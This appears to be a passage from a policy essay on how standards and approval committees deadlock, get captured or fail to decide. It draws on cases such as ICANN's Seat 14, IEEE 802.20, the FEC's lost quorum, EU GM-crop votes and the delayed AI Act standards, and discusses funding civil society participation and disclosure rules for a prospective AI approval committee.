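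The late joiners also caused deadlock. Some countries had joined the subcommittee for document formats, which still had other work to do after the first ballot. In late 2007 Martin Bryan, the outgoing head of one of its working groups, reported that about two-thirds of the new members ignored their duty to vote and that several ballots had failed as a result. Members who join for one decision can block later ones if they lose interest and stop voting but still count towards the committee's quorum.

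The approval did not settle which format governments would use. In August 2008, public IT agencies from Brazil, South Africa and four other countries declared that they could no longer assume an ISO standard was suitable for government use. The United Kingdom, which had eventually voted for OOXML, chose ODF in 2014 for sharing editable government documents. Most offices kept using Microsoft's format, but probably more because its software was popular than because of the vote.

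### One company, many votes at the IEEE

The 802 committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes standards for networks, including Wi-Fi. In its working groups, members normally vote as individuals and earn that right by attending meetings. They are supposed to use their own professional judgement, but a company that can pay for twenty engineers and consultants to attend may end up with twenty votes.

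The IEEE's 802.20 group was writing a standard for mobile broadband, and much of the proposed technology came from Qualcomm. Intel and Motorola, which supported a competing standard, complained about how the group operated. In June 2006 the IEEE's standards board suspended all of the group's work until October, citing a lack of transparency, possible dominance and other irregularities. The group's chair had been consulting for Qualcomm without the group's knowledge.

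The board replaced the group's officers and required participants to declare their affiliations. In July 2007 the IEEE also gave each entity, such as a company and its employees and consultants, a single vote. The group finished its standard, and the IEEE approved it in June 2008.

The new voting rule probably helped, since the group had stopped work entirely and then produced a standard within a year of the change. But the IEEE had also appointed new officers and supervised the group more closely, so the progress cannot be credited to the rule alone. Hardly anyone used the standard, and the group went dormant in 2011. By the time its members resolved their dispute, the industry had largely moved on to other technologies. An AI system awaiting approval would run at least as great a risk of becoming outdated.

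Entity voting also would not have stopped what happened in Sweden, where each company already had one vote. It stops a company from gaining extra votes through its employees, but not through suppliers, customers and consultants that are separate firms. Grouping members by financial ties would cover more cases, but someone would have to decide how strong a tie must be to count, and much of the software industry had some connection with Microsoft.

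A simpler option is a waiting period, under which members could vote on an application only if they had joined before it arrived. This would stop anyone from recruiting voters after learning what was at stake. The IEEE's attendance requirement has a similar effect, but it favours organisations that can afford to send people to every meeting. A waiting period would not, although a large developer that expects to submit a new model every few months could still place its allies on the committee well in advance.

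## How deadlock arises and what takes effect without a decision

Codex can end a deadlock by a simple majority vote. Other bodies remain deadlocked because two blocs can block each other, because a consensus rule lets whoever benefits from delay prolong the talks, or because too many seats are empty for a valid vote. The default outcome then takes effect, and members who like it have little reason to compromise.

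### Seat 14 on ICANN's board

Each house of ICANN's policy council chooses one director for ICANN's board. The users' house, officially the Non-Contracted Parties House (NCPH), fills Seat 14. The GNSO's rules require a candidate to win 60% of all the house's members, which is 7.8 of its 13 votes, so in practice eight. The commercial and non-commercial groups have six votes each, according to NCPH's *About Us*. They can therefore block each other, and the nominating committee's one appointee cannot break the tie.

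In 2011 the members still voted as individuals, and this produced a winner. Mueller (2011), in *NCPH Election for BOARD SEAT 14*, reported that Bill Graham beat Avri Doria by 8 votes to 5. Mueller complained that two non-commercial council members had switched to Graham, who would otherwise have had only six votes, although their group overwhelmingly supported Doria.

Three years later the groups could not agree on whether to keep Bill Graham. *Seat 14 on the ICANN Board* (Robinson 2014) reports that he withdrew in June 2014 so that they could look for a compromise candidate, and that they chose Markus Kummer in August.

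The two groups agreed on new rules in March 2018. Under GNSO's *Non-Contracted Parties House Procedure for Election of the Board Member/ Seat No.14*, each group had one vote, so individual members could no longer vote with the other group as they had in 2011. The appointee became an adviser. The groups' leaders had to agree on a single candidate, who then ran against "none of the above" and needed both votes. If either group voted for "none of the above", the process started again, with no limit on the number of restarts.

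In 2023 the house had to name a director by April 26, six months before ICANN's annual meeting. *ICANN might be a director light after election stalemate* (Murphy, 2023) reported that it was still interviewing candidates in late August. The commercial group had rejected Matthew Shears, who had held the seat since 2017, and then Rafik Dammak. The non-commercial group had rejected the commercial group's choice, Mark Datysgeld, because he lacked ICANN experience. The groups had an informal custom of taking turns, but it did not help, apparently because they disagreed about whose turn it was.

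On August 18 ICANN's chair, Tripti Sinha, demanded a name by the end of the month in a letter that she then published. The house chose Chris Buckridge, a former official of a European internet registry. GNSO's *Notification of Board Seat 14 Selection* (2023) is dated August 31. The choice was four months late but came in time for the annual meeting, so the seat was never empty.

ICANN's general counsel had pointed out in May that if the house chose nobody by the meeting, Shears would keep the seat while the search went on, assuming he was willing. Shears was the non-commercial group's original first choice, so this default gave the commercial group more reason to compromise. *Buckridge to replace Shears on ICANN board* (Murphy, 2023) notes that Buckridge was indeed one of the non-commercial group's nominees. But a public rebuke from the chair could also explain why both groups suddenly agreed,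 and we can't tell from one election which mattered more.

Three volunteers from each group began rewriting the procedure in January 2024, and both groups approved the result on July 15, 2025, according to McGrady's *Motion to replace ANNEX 7*. Under the new procedure, which governed the 2026 selection, the house had to decide eight months before the deadline whether everyone was happy to reappoint the incumbent. If not, each group would appoint members to a search committee, and the incumbent would compete with the other applicants. Samme-Nlar (2025) told the non-commercial group's members in *Information regarding Board Seat 14* that the group had asked for the open search.

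The search committee ranked the applicants but had no power to pick one. Its neutral chair, Paul McGrady, who did not rank anyone, explained the method at a March meeting recorded in ICANN's *NCPH Work Session* (2026). The committee showed each member's scores anonymously, because an average of 3 could mean that everyone gave a 3, or that half the house gave a 1 and the other half a 5. The two groups could then look for an applicant both could accept, but the procedure did not specify how they should reach final agreement.

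The house's chairs reported on March 18 that it had reached a consensus on time to nominate Buckridge again, in an email that Agnew (2026) forwarded. GNSO's *Notification of Board Seat 14 Selection* (2026) followed on April 16. But Dammak, who by then chaired the non-commercial group, was less positive in June, according to a later transcript, ICANN's *NCPH Work Session* (2026). He said his group had known that the commercial side was unlikely to change its mind, and had concluded that holding out would not build trust. The house still had no tie-breaker, and he did not want either group to have to give in just to move forward.

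The concession was probably small, since Buckridge had been the non-commercial group's own nominee in 2023 and its members said in June that they had no problem with him. The groups have therefore not had to use the new procedure to choose between two candidates they really dislike. Its earlier start and fuller information may help groups find a compromise, but only if one exists.

The policy council has also failed to elect its own chair. In October 2015, James Bladel, the candidate of the registries and registrars, lost to "none of the above" (Murphy, 2015, *Go Daddy veep loses ICANN election to "none of the above"*). Under a proposed revision of the rules (GNSO, 2016), the council's two vice-chairs, one from each house, would take over temporarily if there were no new chair when the old one's term ended. This default is more neutral than leaving an incumbent in place, because neither house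 gets its own candidate by holding out.

### Consensus and the value of delay

Under a consensus rule, a member can hold up a decision by continuing to object, and sometimes delay is worth more to that member than any likely agreement. Suppose a company expects a new standard to cost it $1 million a month and spends $50,000 a month on the negotiations. Each month of delay saves it a net $950,000. It has no reason to reach an agreement unless someone sets a deadline or threatens it with something worse.

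The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, ran into this problem with Do Not Track, a browser setting that signals that a user does not want websites to track them. In 2011 it set up a working group with browser makers, advertising companies, privacy advocates and academics. Sending the signal was technically easy, but the members disagreed about what a website should do when it received one. Privacy advocates wanted limits on collecting data, while much of the advertising industry wanted to stop showing targeted adverts but keep collecting data for other purposes.

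In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would switch the signal on by default. Advertisers objected that a default signal would not express a user's choice, and the dispute worsened. In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertising industry's main proposal. The privacy researcher Jonathan Mayer resigned that month because he saw no prospect of agreement, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry coalition, left in September.

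The group later published detailed specifications, but the W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few browsers and websites supported them. Meanwhile, companies remained free to ignore the signal, and most did. This default outcome was the one the advertising industry could most easily accept. That does not prove that advertisers stalled on purpose, since privacy advocates also refused compromises and Microsoft's decision made agreement harder. The chairs formally broke the deadlock by ruling against the industry, but the ruling made little difference because compliance was voluntary.

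In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe looked for the same effect across many standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic technical rules by "rough consensus". The Task Force's committees became much slower to agree between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. Simcoe used participants' email addresses to estimate how many came from companies. He compared documents meant to become standards, which could favor one company's technology over another's, with documents that only gave information or described experiments, which companies had less reason to fight over.

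Proposed standards took longer when commercial participation was higher, but the other documents did not. If the cause had been larger committees or harder technology, both types should have taken longer. The comparison is good evidence that money at stake slows consensus, although harder technical problems might still have delayed the proposed standards more. It doesn't show that the extra time was wasted, because a slow committee may write a better standard.

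An AI approval committee could reverse these incentives if a developer needs its consent before deployment, because delay then costs the developer money and benefits a competitor or a determined opponent of the system. If the system is already on sale and the committee is deciding whether to restrict it, the developer gains from delay, as the advertisers did.

### The late standards for the AI Act

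The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI systems, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025. JTC 21 is responsible for the work, and its balance between business and other interests is in dispute.

Commercial conflict may have contributed, but there is also a good technical explanation. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a standard needs tests that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results. The same AI model can give different answers to the same input, companies often update their models after release, and researchers have few mature tests for problems such as bias. An error rate that is tolerable in content moderation might be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so one general standard can't set limits for every use.

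JTC 21 also could not adopt an existing international standard on managing AI. The European Commission judged that standard unsuitable because its concept of risk differed from the AI Act's. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. JTC 21 might have missed the deadline even if all its members had wanted the same thing.

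In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a shortcut to make the standards available by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would receive each draft for information and final comments before it went to a public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave comments from the enquiry for the next version.

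One serious objection to this plan is that choosing from people who are already active favours organisations that could afford to take part from the beginning. A more important one is that a consumer group could find a real flaw during the enquiry and still see the standard published with it. If the Commission accepted that version, companies could then rely on it to show compliance with the law while JTC 21 prepared the next one.

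CEN and CENELEC defend the shortcut as exceptional and temporary. They say they consulted the European organisations for consumers, workers, the environment and small firms, and that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. National bodies can still give a draft a negative result at that stage. Delay also has drawbacks. Bisconti and Galisai note that without standards each company must devise its own proof of compliance, which is probably easier for a large company with many lawyers than for a small one.

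Letting a few people write the text is a reasonable way to speed up a large committee, where a handful of members often do most of the drafting anyway. Postponing the comments is harder to justify, because CEN and CENELEC could have required the group to fix serious safety problems before publication and postponed only minor comments.

By October 21, 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one of the requested standards, on quality management systems, and the rest were still in development. When they defended the shortcut, they were already about to send the draft of that standard out for enquiry, so its publication is weak evidence that the small group worked.

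In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. The duties for uses such as screening job applicants were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2, 2027, so applicants will wait sixteen months longer for the protection. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as machinery move from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Companies that wanted more time benefited from the missed deadlines, whether or not anyone had deliberately slowed the work on the standards.

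### Committees with too few members

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the law on campaign money, can deadlock even when all its members are present. It has six seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. Most important decisions need four votes, so a three-to-three split along party lines blocks them. Congress set these rules to stop one party from using the agency against the other, but a tied vote usually ends a case without any penalty.

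Vacancies can also stop a body from acting. The FEC needs four members for a quorum, and at the end of August 2019 a resignation left it with three. The Senate confirmed a fourth in May 2020, but another member resigned that summer, and the FEC did not regain a quorum until December. For most of the 2020 presidential campaign it could not open investigations, impose fines or issue formal advice. Its staff kept publishing candidates' financial reports and receiving complaints, but the time limit for seeking penalties continued to run.

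The FEC lost its quorum again at the end of April 2025, and by October only two commissioners remained. Members whose terms have expired can stay until they are replaced, as Shears could have done at ICANN, but this does not help when members resign or the president removes them. The president nominates new members and the Senate confirms them, so politicians can disable the agency without changing the law or winning a vote inside it.

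Vacancies can also make decisions harder while a body still has a quorum. With four FEC members left, any one of them can block a decision that needs four votes. Similarly, if a twelve-member AI committee always needed eight votes, three empty seats would let two members block a proposal instead of five. Requiring two-thirds of the members present would avoid this, but would let a smaller group make the decision.

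A committee that lacks a quorum cannot safely keep making decisions. The US National Labor Relations Board has five seats, but from early 2008 to early 2010 it had only two members, who decided almost 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the two had lacked the authority to decide them. An AI developer that put a product on the market with a depleted committee's approval could likewise find that the committee had lacked the authority to grant it.

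A committee could protect itself against resignations and ordinary absences by naming a substitute for every seat. It could also count members who deliberately stay away toward its quorum. Neither rule helps much if one official makes all the appointments and chooses to appoint nobody, so automatic replacement or a second appointing authority would be safer.

### Modified crops and the European Commission

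The EU has a set procedure for deadlocked votes on genetically modified (GM) crops. The European Food Safety Authority assesses a crop, the European Commission drafts a decision, and representatives of the member governments vote on it. Approval or rejection needs a qualified majority, which today means at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches that, the governments vote again in an appeal committee. If that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission may adopt its own draft.

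Governments have repeatedly failed to reach a qualified majority for or against authorising GM food and feed. The Commission has then usually authorised the product because the safety assessment was favourable. In 2015 it complained that this procedure, meant for exceptional cases, had become the norm.

Abstentions help explain why. At Codex they do not count, but in these EU votes they make both approval and rejection harder because they add nothing to either side's total. A fallback decider can itself cause some deadlocks, because a government can abstain or vote no, expect the Commission to approve the crop anyway, and tell its voters that Brussels was responsible.

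In 2017 the Commission proposed counting only the votes for and against in the appeal committee, and publishing how each government had voted. The proposal stalled, and governments that benefit from avoiding responsibility have little reason to support it.

The body meant to break a deadlock can also fail to decide. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 for permission to grow its insect-resistant maize 1507 in the EU. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. When ministers considered the maize in February 2014, 19 countries opposed it, five supported it and four abstained. The opponents still lacked a qualified majority under the weighted voting system then in use. The Commission said the rules obliged it to authorise the crop, but it did not do so, and further votes in 2017 were also inconclusive.

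Instead, a 2015 EU law made it easier for governments to ban the cultivation of a GM crop on their own territory even if the EU has approved it, and more than half of them used the law that year. As with Codex standards, a country that opposed the joint decision could still apply its own rule. A national ban can be enforced on a maize field, but it would be harder to enforce on an AI model that people can access from anywhere.

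### Choosing what happens without a decision

The default matters more as the threshold rises. Suppose twelve members each have an even chance of favouring approval or refusal, and the committee needs the same number of votes for either decision. If it needs seven votes, it deadlocks only on a six-six split, which happens 23% of the time. If it needs eight, it deadlocks 61% of the time, and if it needs nine, 85%. Real members don't vote at random, and clear cases would produce fewer deadlocks. But even if each member had a 70% chance of favouring approval, a threshold of eight would leave 27% of applications to be settled by the default.

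| If the committee does not decide | Who gains from deadlock | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The application fails | Competitors and opponents of the system | Useful systems stay off the market |
| The application succeeds | The developer and its allies | Unsafe systems get through without support |
| Another body decides | Whoever expects that body to agree with them | Members avoid hard decisions, or someone captures the other body |

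American drug law once followed the second rule. Under a 1938 statute, a company could generally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Doctors in other countries then linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in 1962. That year Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

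Kelsey's delay prevented great harm, but she could delay only because she found a way around the default and resisted pressure from the company. Approval by default also rewards applicants who swamp a committee with documents shortly before the deadline. It makes more sense for a minor update to a system the committee already knows well, where most changes are harmless and the committee can withdraw its approval later.

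Refusing an application by default when the body deadlocks protects the public better against a dangerous new system, but it lets a minority of members keep a competitor's product off the market without explaining why. Requiring those members to give written reasons, and letting the applicant appeal, would make this harder to hide.

A deadline only fixes when the default takes effect, and it can also make a committee careless. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a review deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times, although FDA staff disputed the analysis. Reviewers would presumably be under more pressure if a missed deadline triggered automatic approval, which it does not at the FDA. One possible safeguard is to let a committee extend the deadline once, for a fixed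 period, if it names the test result it is waiting for.

Handing an undecided application to another body keeps the process moving, and the members may compromise if none of them can predict what that body will do. They have less reason to compromise when they can predict it, as in the GM votes. Those votes are also a reason to give the second body its own deadline, and a default that takes effect if it misses that deadline.

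The AI Act has a fallback of this kind for standards. If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of compliance as it would from following a harmonised standard. This could push JTC 21 towards agreement, because members who dislike the Commission's likely text would have a reason to settle their differences first.

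The Commission did not use the power when the deadlines passed. It told the European Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications for the time being but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It added that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It may have been right to wait, since its officials would have faced the same technical problems with fewer experts. But a fallback puts little pressure on anyone if its holder is reluctant to use it, and in this case the law's start date moved instead.

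In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standards in general. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and clarify when common specifications can serve as a fallback. Companies could use interim documents to help show compliance while a full standard was in preparation, and other standards organisations could contribute to urgent work. The proposal would also strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities.

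The Commission estimates that these changes would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. That would be an improvement for machinery, but AI developers replace their models several times in four years. For AI, the interim documents may matter more than the deadlines, because they would give companies something to follow before the experts had settled every dispute. They would also give whoever drafted them an advantage, since companies that had built their products around an interim text would resist changing it. The European Parliament and the member governments still have to agree on the proposal.

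## Paying for civil society to take part

The Commission's proposed regulation would strengthen the duty to involve civil society in writing standards, but that duty does not fund their participation. Civil society groups can already join many standards committees, sometimes for free. Most stay away or send one person where a company sends a team.

The economist Mancur Olson explained the underlying problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a strict testing rule would cost each of five AI developers €2 million and would be worth €3 to each of ten million job applicants. The applicants together would gain €30 million, three times what the developers would lose. A developer could sensibly spend €500,000 fighting the rule, but an applicant who gave €10 to a campaign for it would lose money. Applicants would also benefit from the rule whether or not they contributed, so most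 would leave the campaign to others. Industry will therefore take part without a subsidy, but the applicants' representatives probably need one.

### What a free seat costs

*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on a workshop for civil society groups and interviews with people who work on JTC 21's standards for the AI Act. Interviewees said that a standard takes two to five years, and closer to five in a new field like AI. An expert from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) needed to spend two to ten hours a month on each standard. Over five years that comes to 120 to 600 hours per standard, and JTC 21 writes several at once.

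For *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts in 2024. One of them gave about 300 hours a year to a single working group. Experts who tried to follow everything could have 11 hours of meetings a week, and some joined two meetings at once on two computers.

Occasional attendance achieves little. Other members tend to disregard someone who joins late in the process, and a person who misses one meeting may not understand the proposal at the next. Chiara Giovannini of the consumer organisation ANEC told Galvagna that some national consumer groups had missed meetings, lost their good standing under the national body's rules, and then had their contributions ignored. A company with a team can avoid missing a meeting when an expert is ill by sending someone else.

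Travel is another expense, because committees hold their full meetings all over the world. Academics can apply for EU-funded StandICT grants, but according to Gornet these support only a few dozen people across all digital standards, and the assessors sometimes turn down experienced applicants. Academics also get little career credit for the work, since standards do not name their authors.

National standards bodies usually charge a membership fee. Academics and small firms may be exempt, though some of Gornet's interviewees had trouble getting the exemption. Some national bodies charge people to read a draft during its public enquiry, according to ANEC and BEUC's *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024).

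Free documents would help, but somebody would have to replace the income that standards bodies earn by selling access. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that this income pays for organising meetings and checking quality. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, and ISO and IEC went to court in response. The European Commission reads the ruling as covering finished standards that it has formally cited. On that reading, groups do not gain access to drafts, which they need if they want to change the text.

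The largest cost is staff. ANEC and BEUC estimate that an organisation would need three full-time AI experts just to follow the standards for the AI Act. They were asking for more funding, which gave them a reason to estimate high. But JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards, has five working groups that can each meet a couple of times a week, and experts must also read and comment on drafts between meetings. Civil society groups must compete with AI companies to hire these experts.

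Both interview studies are small and rely on what participants said about their own difficulties. The accounts are still fairly convincing because some industry experts agreed with them, telling Gornet that they did not understand how academics managed to stay involved.

The ETUC expert thought unions would struggle to find people who wanted to work on AI standards, even with more funding. Giovannini once asked a coalition of 15 civil society groups that specialised in AI policy how to reword ambiguous requirements in the AI Act, and got no feedback. Some of the budget may therefore have to go on training and recruitment before it can pay for anyone to attend.

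### The EU's grants

The EU funds four organisations, each representing a different interest, to take part in standards work. The amounts in the table are yearly averages from the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, and they cover every field of standards, from toys to machinery. The last column shows the share of each grant that would go on three AI experts if each cost €100,000 a year, a figure that is invented but not extravagant.

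| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly grant | Share needed for three AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | 18% |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | 22% |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | 36% |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | 82% |

ETUC could not afford the three experts without giving up most of its other work on standards. It still takes part in several of JTC 21's working groups, which suggests that an organisation can do quite a lot with a small grant if it chooses its priorities carefully.

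A grant may enable a group to attend meetings without helping it contribute anything useful, and even useful contributions may not change the body's decisions. Evaluations therefore need to distinguish between attendance, contributions and changed decisions.

The Commission's own evaluation of EU standards law, published in June 2025, mostly covers attendance and activity. It found that the grants offset most of the four organisations' costs and that they participated more in technical groups. The organisations still struggled with the length and cost of the process, the way standards bodies are run, and a shortage of people with the right skills.

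There is also good evidence that ETUC has contributed. In January 2023, JTC 21 set up the inclusiveness group that ETUC chairs, on a joint initiative from ETUC and Small Business Standards. ANEC later supplied a co-chair. After its survey of members, the group proposed ways to widen participation. It also reviews ETUC's public newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which tells outsiders about the work and reached its twelfth edition in December 2025. These activities make it easier for other groups to join, but give ETUC no direct control over what the standards require.

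None of the four has a vote, but they can appeal against a decision. ANEC can also submit a formal opinion on a draft, according to its *Ongoing and past projects*. Giovannini told Galvagna that ANEC appeals less often than it would like because appeals take too much work.

Evidence that the grants changed decisions is mostly anecdotal. After ETUC commented on a 60-page standard, its suggestions appeared in one footnote. ANEC worked on another standard for six years and changed one line. These results are better than they sound. The leader of an ISO working group on AI said that even industry experts are lucky to get one to three lines into a final text, and one line can matter a great deal if it sets a safety limit.

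Two disputes over consumer products are more informative. In one, ANEC gathered evidence from specialists in burns hospitals that the usual surface temperatures of household appliances were unsafe, but by Giovannini's account the industry representatives kept the existing limits in an international standard. In the other, a group drawn mainly from Europe's five dominant lift manufacturers chose a colour contrast for lift buttons that was too low for people with poor sight, and the Commission refused to cite the resulting standard. ANEC had taken part in the drafting, so its objections may have helped the Commission spot the problem, although the Commission could have found it alone.

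ANEC and BEUC also say that ANEC played an essential part in European appliance standards that take account of children, older people and people with disabilities. ANEC is judging its own work here, but the claim is plausible because it led the revision of those standards. Testing the claim fairly would require evidence of what the committee would have written without ANEC.

### The Codex Trust Fund

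Some governments also struggle to pay for attendance. In 2004 the two UN agencies behind Codex, the FAO and the WHO, started a trust fund to help developing countries and countries in economic transition take part. In one early debate, according to a record published by the FAO, some members wanted the fund to pay only for attendance at meetings, while others wanted it to pay for training and stronger national Codex offices as well.

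Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund* reports that the first Codex Trust Fund had supported over 2,300 participants and trained more than 1,200 people by the time it ended in 2015. These figures measure attendance and training, not how much delegates influenced the standards.

According to WHO (2025), evaluators examined the first fund's results between June 2014 and February 2015 to help decide what should follow it. The second fund started in 2016 and aimed to make participation more effective. It began 43 projects involving 62 countries, and Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* says these improved countries' capacity and made policymakers more aware of Codex. Such improvements could well lead to better contributions, but they don't show that contributions have improved.

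Attendance at Codex remains very uneven, as the records of its nutrition committee show. That does not prove the fund failed, because attendance might have been worse without it. A better test would compare countries' attendance before, during and after they received support, and check whether they kept coming once they had to pay their own costs.

The second fund was severely short of money in 2025. Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025) reported that the fund faced "serious financial constraints", could not start new projects and had paused several existing ones. After the Codex session that November, the baby-food campaign network IBFAN's *Global Trade* (2025) referred to the fund's "closure". But the FAO had said only, in a news item during the session, that the fund might have to be restructured or rethought, so the closure was unconfirmed at that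 point.

The FAO's item also announced a new Codex standard "thanks in part to" the fund. This comes closest to showing that the fund changed a decision, but the FAO helps run the fund, and the claim covers only one standard, which other countries might have proposed anyway.

### Paying for useful evidence

Since the 1980s, California's Public Utilities Commission, which sets electricity and gas prices, has paid customers' groups that join its cases as intervenors to argue for their own interests, for example by opposing a price rise. Attendance alone doesn't qualify a group for payment. It must show that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision, and that covering its own costs would cause it significant financial hardship.

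A contribution generally counts as substantial if the commission adopted at least part of the group's factual claims, legal arguments or recommendations. The group then claims its lawyers' and experts' fees at no more than market rates, and the commission can cut a claim for work that duplicated someone else's. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers. Awards total millions of dollars a year, and a group can receive several hundred thousand dollars for a large case.

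The awards leave an unusually good record, because the commission has to explain what each group contributed to its decision. But they are weak evidence that the money changed decisions, since the commission is judging its own reasoning and might have reached the same conclusion from its staff's analysis. Groups also have some incentive to avoid arguments they expect the commissioners to dislike, even when those arguments are right.

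Stronger evidence comes from a related arrangement, the permanent public offices that represent consumers in utility cases in many US states. *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014), by Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller, looked directly at regulators' decisions and found that states with such offices allowed electricity companies lower returns on shareholders' money. However, states that set up these offices may already have had regulators tougher on utilities, and lower returns are good for consumers only if companies still invest enough.

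California's system would need changes before it could work for an AI approval committee. Intervenors receive nothing until after the decision, so a small group has to borrow or use its reserves, possibly for more than a year. A group that wanted to test an AI system independently would have to pay for engineers and computing in advance. The rule could then leave it unpaid if it tested the system thoroughly and found no danger, although that result would be useful to the committee. Paying part of an agreed budget in advance, whatever the result, would solve both problems, but someone would have to choose which groups deserved the money.

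### Who controls the money

Whoever chooses which groups to pay can favour those that agree with them. In 1975 the US Congress let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, pay groups to take part when it wrote certain rules. Businesses that opposed the rules complained that the FTC mostly paid groups that supported its staff's proposals. The FTC could not easily disprove this, because it chose which of its supporters and critics to fund. Congress restricted the scheme in 1980 and later repealed it.

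The EU's grants create a similar dependence, since the Commission funds the four organisations, requests the standards and decides whether to accept them. ANEC and BEUC both receive EU money, yet in a 2024 paper they criticised the Commission for leaving questions about fundamental rights to standards bodies. So the grants do not prevent public criticism, although it is harder to know what funded groups choose not to say.

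ANEC and BEUC also worried about how secure the funding was. The current EU spending programme recognises the four organisations as recipients, but it ends in 2027, and ANEC and BEUC did not know whether the next one would recognise the four as well. A group whose grant is up for renewal has the most reason to be careful. EU grants to campaign groups have also become politically controversial. In April 2025 the Commission acknowledged that some work plans attached to environmental groups' grants had included undue lobbying.

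ANEC has reduced its dependence by finding other funders. The Mercator Foundation paid for a project on AI standards from 2022 to 2024. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from several foundations, then paid for a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries. Having several funders is safer than having one, but the task force's programme covered only one year, and an AI standard may take five years.

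Multi-year funding would suit the work better, though it can entrench whoever gets it. ANEC and BEUC want EU law to name the four existing organisations as permanent recipients, which would protect them from both political pressure and competition. To qualify for one of the four places, an organisation needs mandates from groups in at least two-thirds of EU countries, and none of the groups at Galvagna's workshop met this condition. Organisations concerned with privacy, elections or education do not fit any of the four categories, even though the AI Act affects all three subjects.

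Established organisations can defend their position on practical grounds. Few people understand AI and standards and want to work for consumers, so it makes sense to employ them in one place. ETUC circulates documents to national unions, which can comment without attending every meeting. But a general consumer organisation may know little about a particular group. One JTC 21 expert told Galvagna that a banking standard would benefit from someone who understood homelessness.

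ANEC and BEUC propose that the Commission list extra organisations with relevant expertise in each request for standards and give them free, direct access. This would bring in more specialists, but they would still have to cover all their other costs. A funder could also reserve part of its budget for groups that have never had a grant, and pay individuals for their time. That seems sensible, although evidence that it changes decisions is lacking.

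ANEC and BEUC suggest that companies could indirectly finance civil society through a common fund at each national standards body. But companies might gain influence over their critics if they chose the recipients or could threaten to stop paying. Even a compulsory charge can give companies influence, as it does in US drug regulation. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry.

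California largely avoids this problem because a utility has to pay whatever the commission awards and has no say over who receives it. An AI levy could work the same way if the law fixed its rate and companies had no part in renewing it or spending the money.

Independent trustees could then distribute the levy in grants lasting several years. Energy Consumers Australia, which started work in 2015, is close to this model. Charges on energy companies fund it, and it has its own board, represents households and small businesses, and makes grants to other groups. Governments influence who sits on the board, so it is more independent of industry than of politicians. It shows that such a fund can operate for years, but provides little evidence about whether the groups it pays win better decisions.

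## Disclosure, recusal and outside review

Funding can help civil society groups attend a meeting, but they still need to know whom the other participants represent. Disclosure can give them this information before the committee decides. Recusal means that a member with a conflict of interest withdraws from the decision and does not vote. Outside review can correct the decision afterwards.

### ICANN's disclosure code

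For years, ICANN has asked people who work on its policies for statements of interest. The policy council's form covers a person's employer, their financial ties to companies that have contracts with ICANN, and anyone they represent, paid or unpaid. But lawyers could withhold a client's name if their professional ethics required it, so a lawyer could argue for looser rules on new domain endings without revealing that a client planned to apply for one.

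On September 14, 2025, ICANN's board adopted a code of conduct without this exemption. The code (ICANN, 2025) requires all participants to disclose the interests that influence their participation, including jobs, clients, family ties and non-trivial shareholdings. Anyone who cannot disclose an interest must stay out of that issue and may not comment on it even at a public session, but can still watch meetings and read the mailing lists.

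Much of the code addresses ways that participants could hide an interest. Consultants must name the clients they are working for at ICANN, and researchers must name the funders of relevant research. A trade association must list its member organisations, and if only some of them pay for a campaign, it should identify those. Government representatives, however, do not have to say who lobbied them, so a company that works through a friendly ministry can stay hidden.

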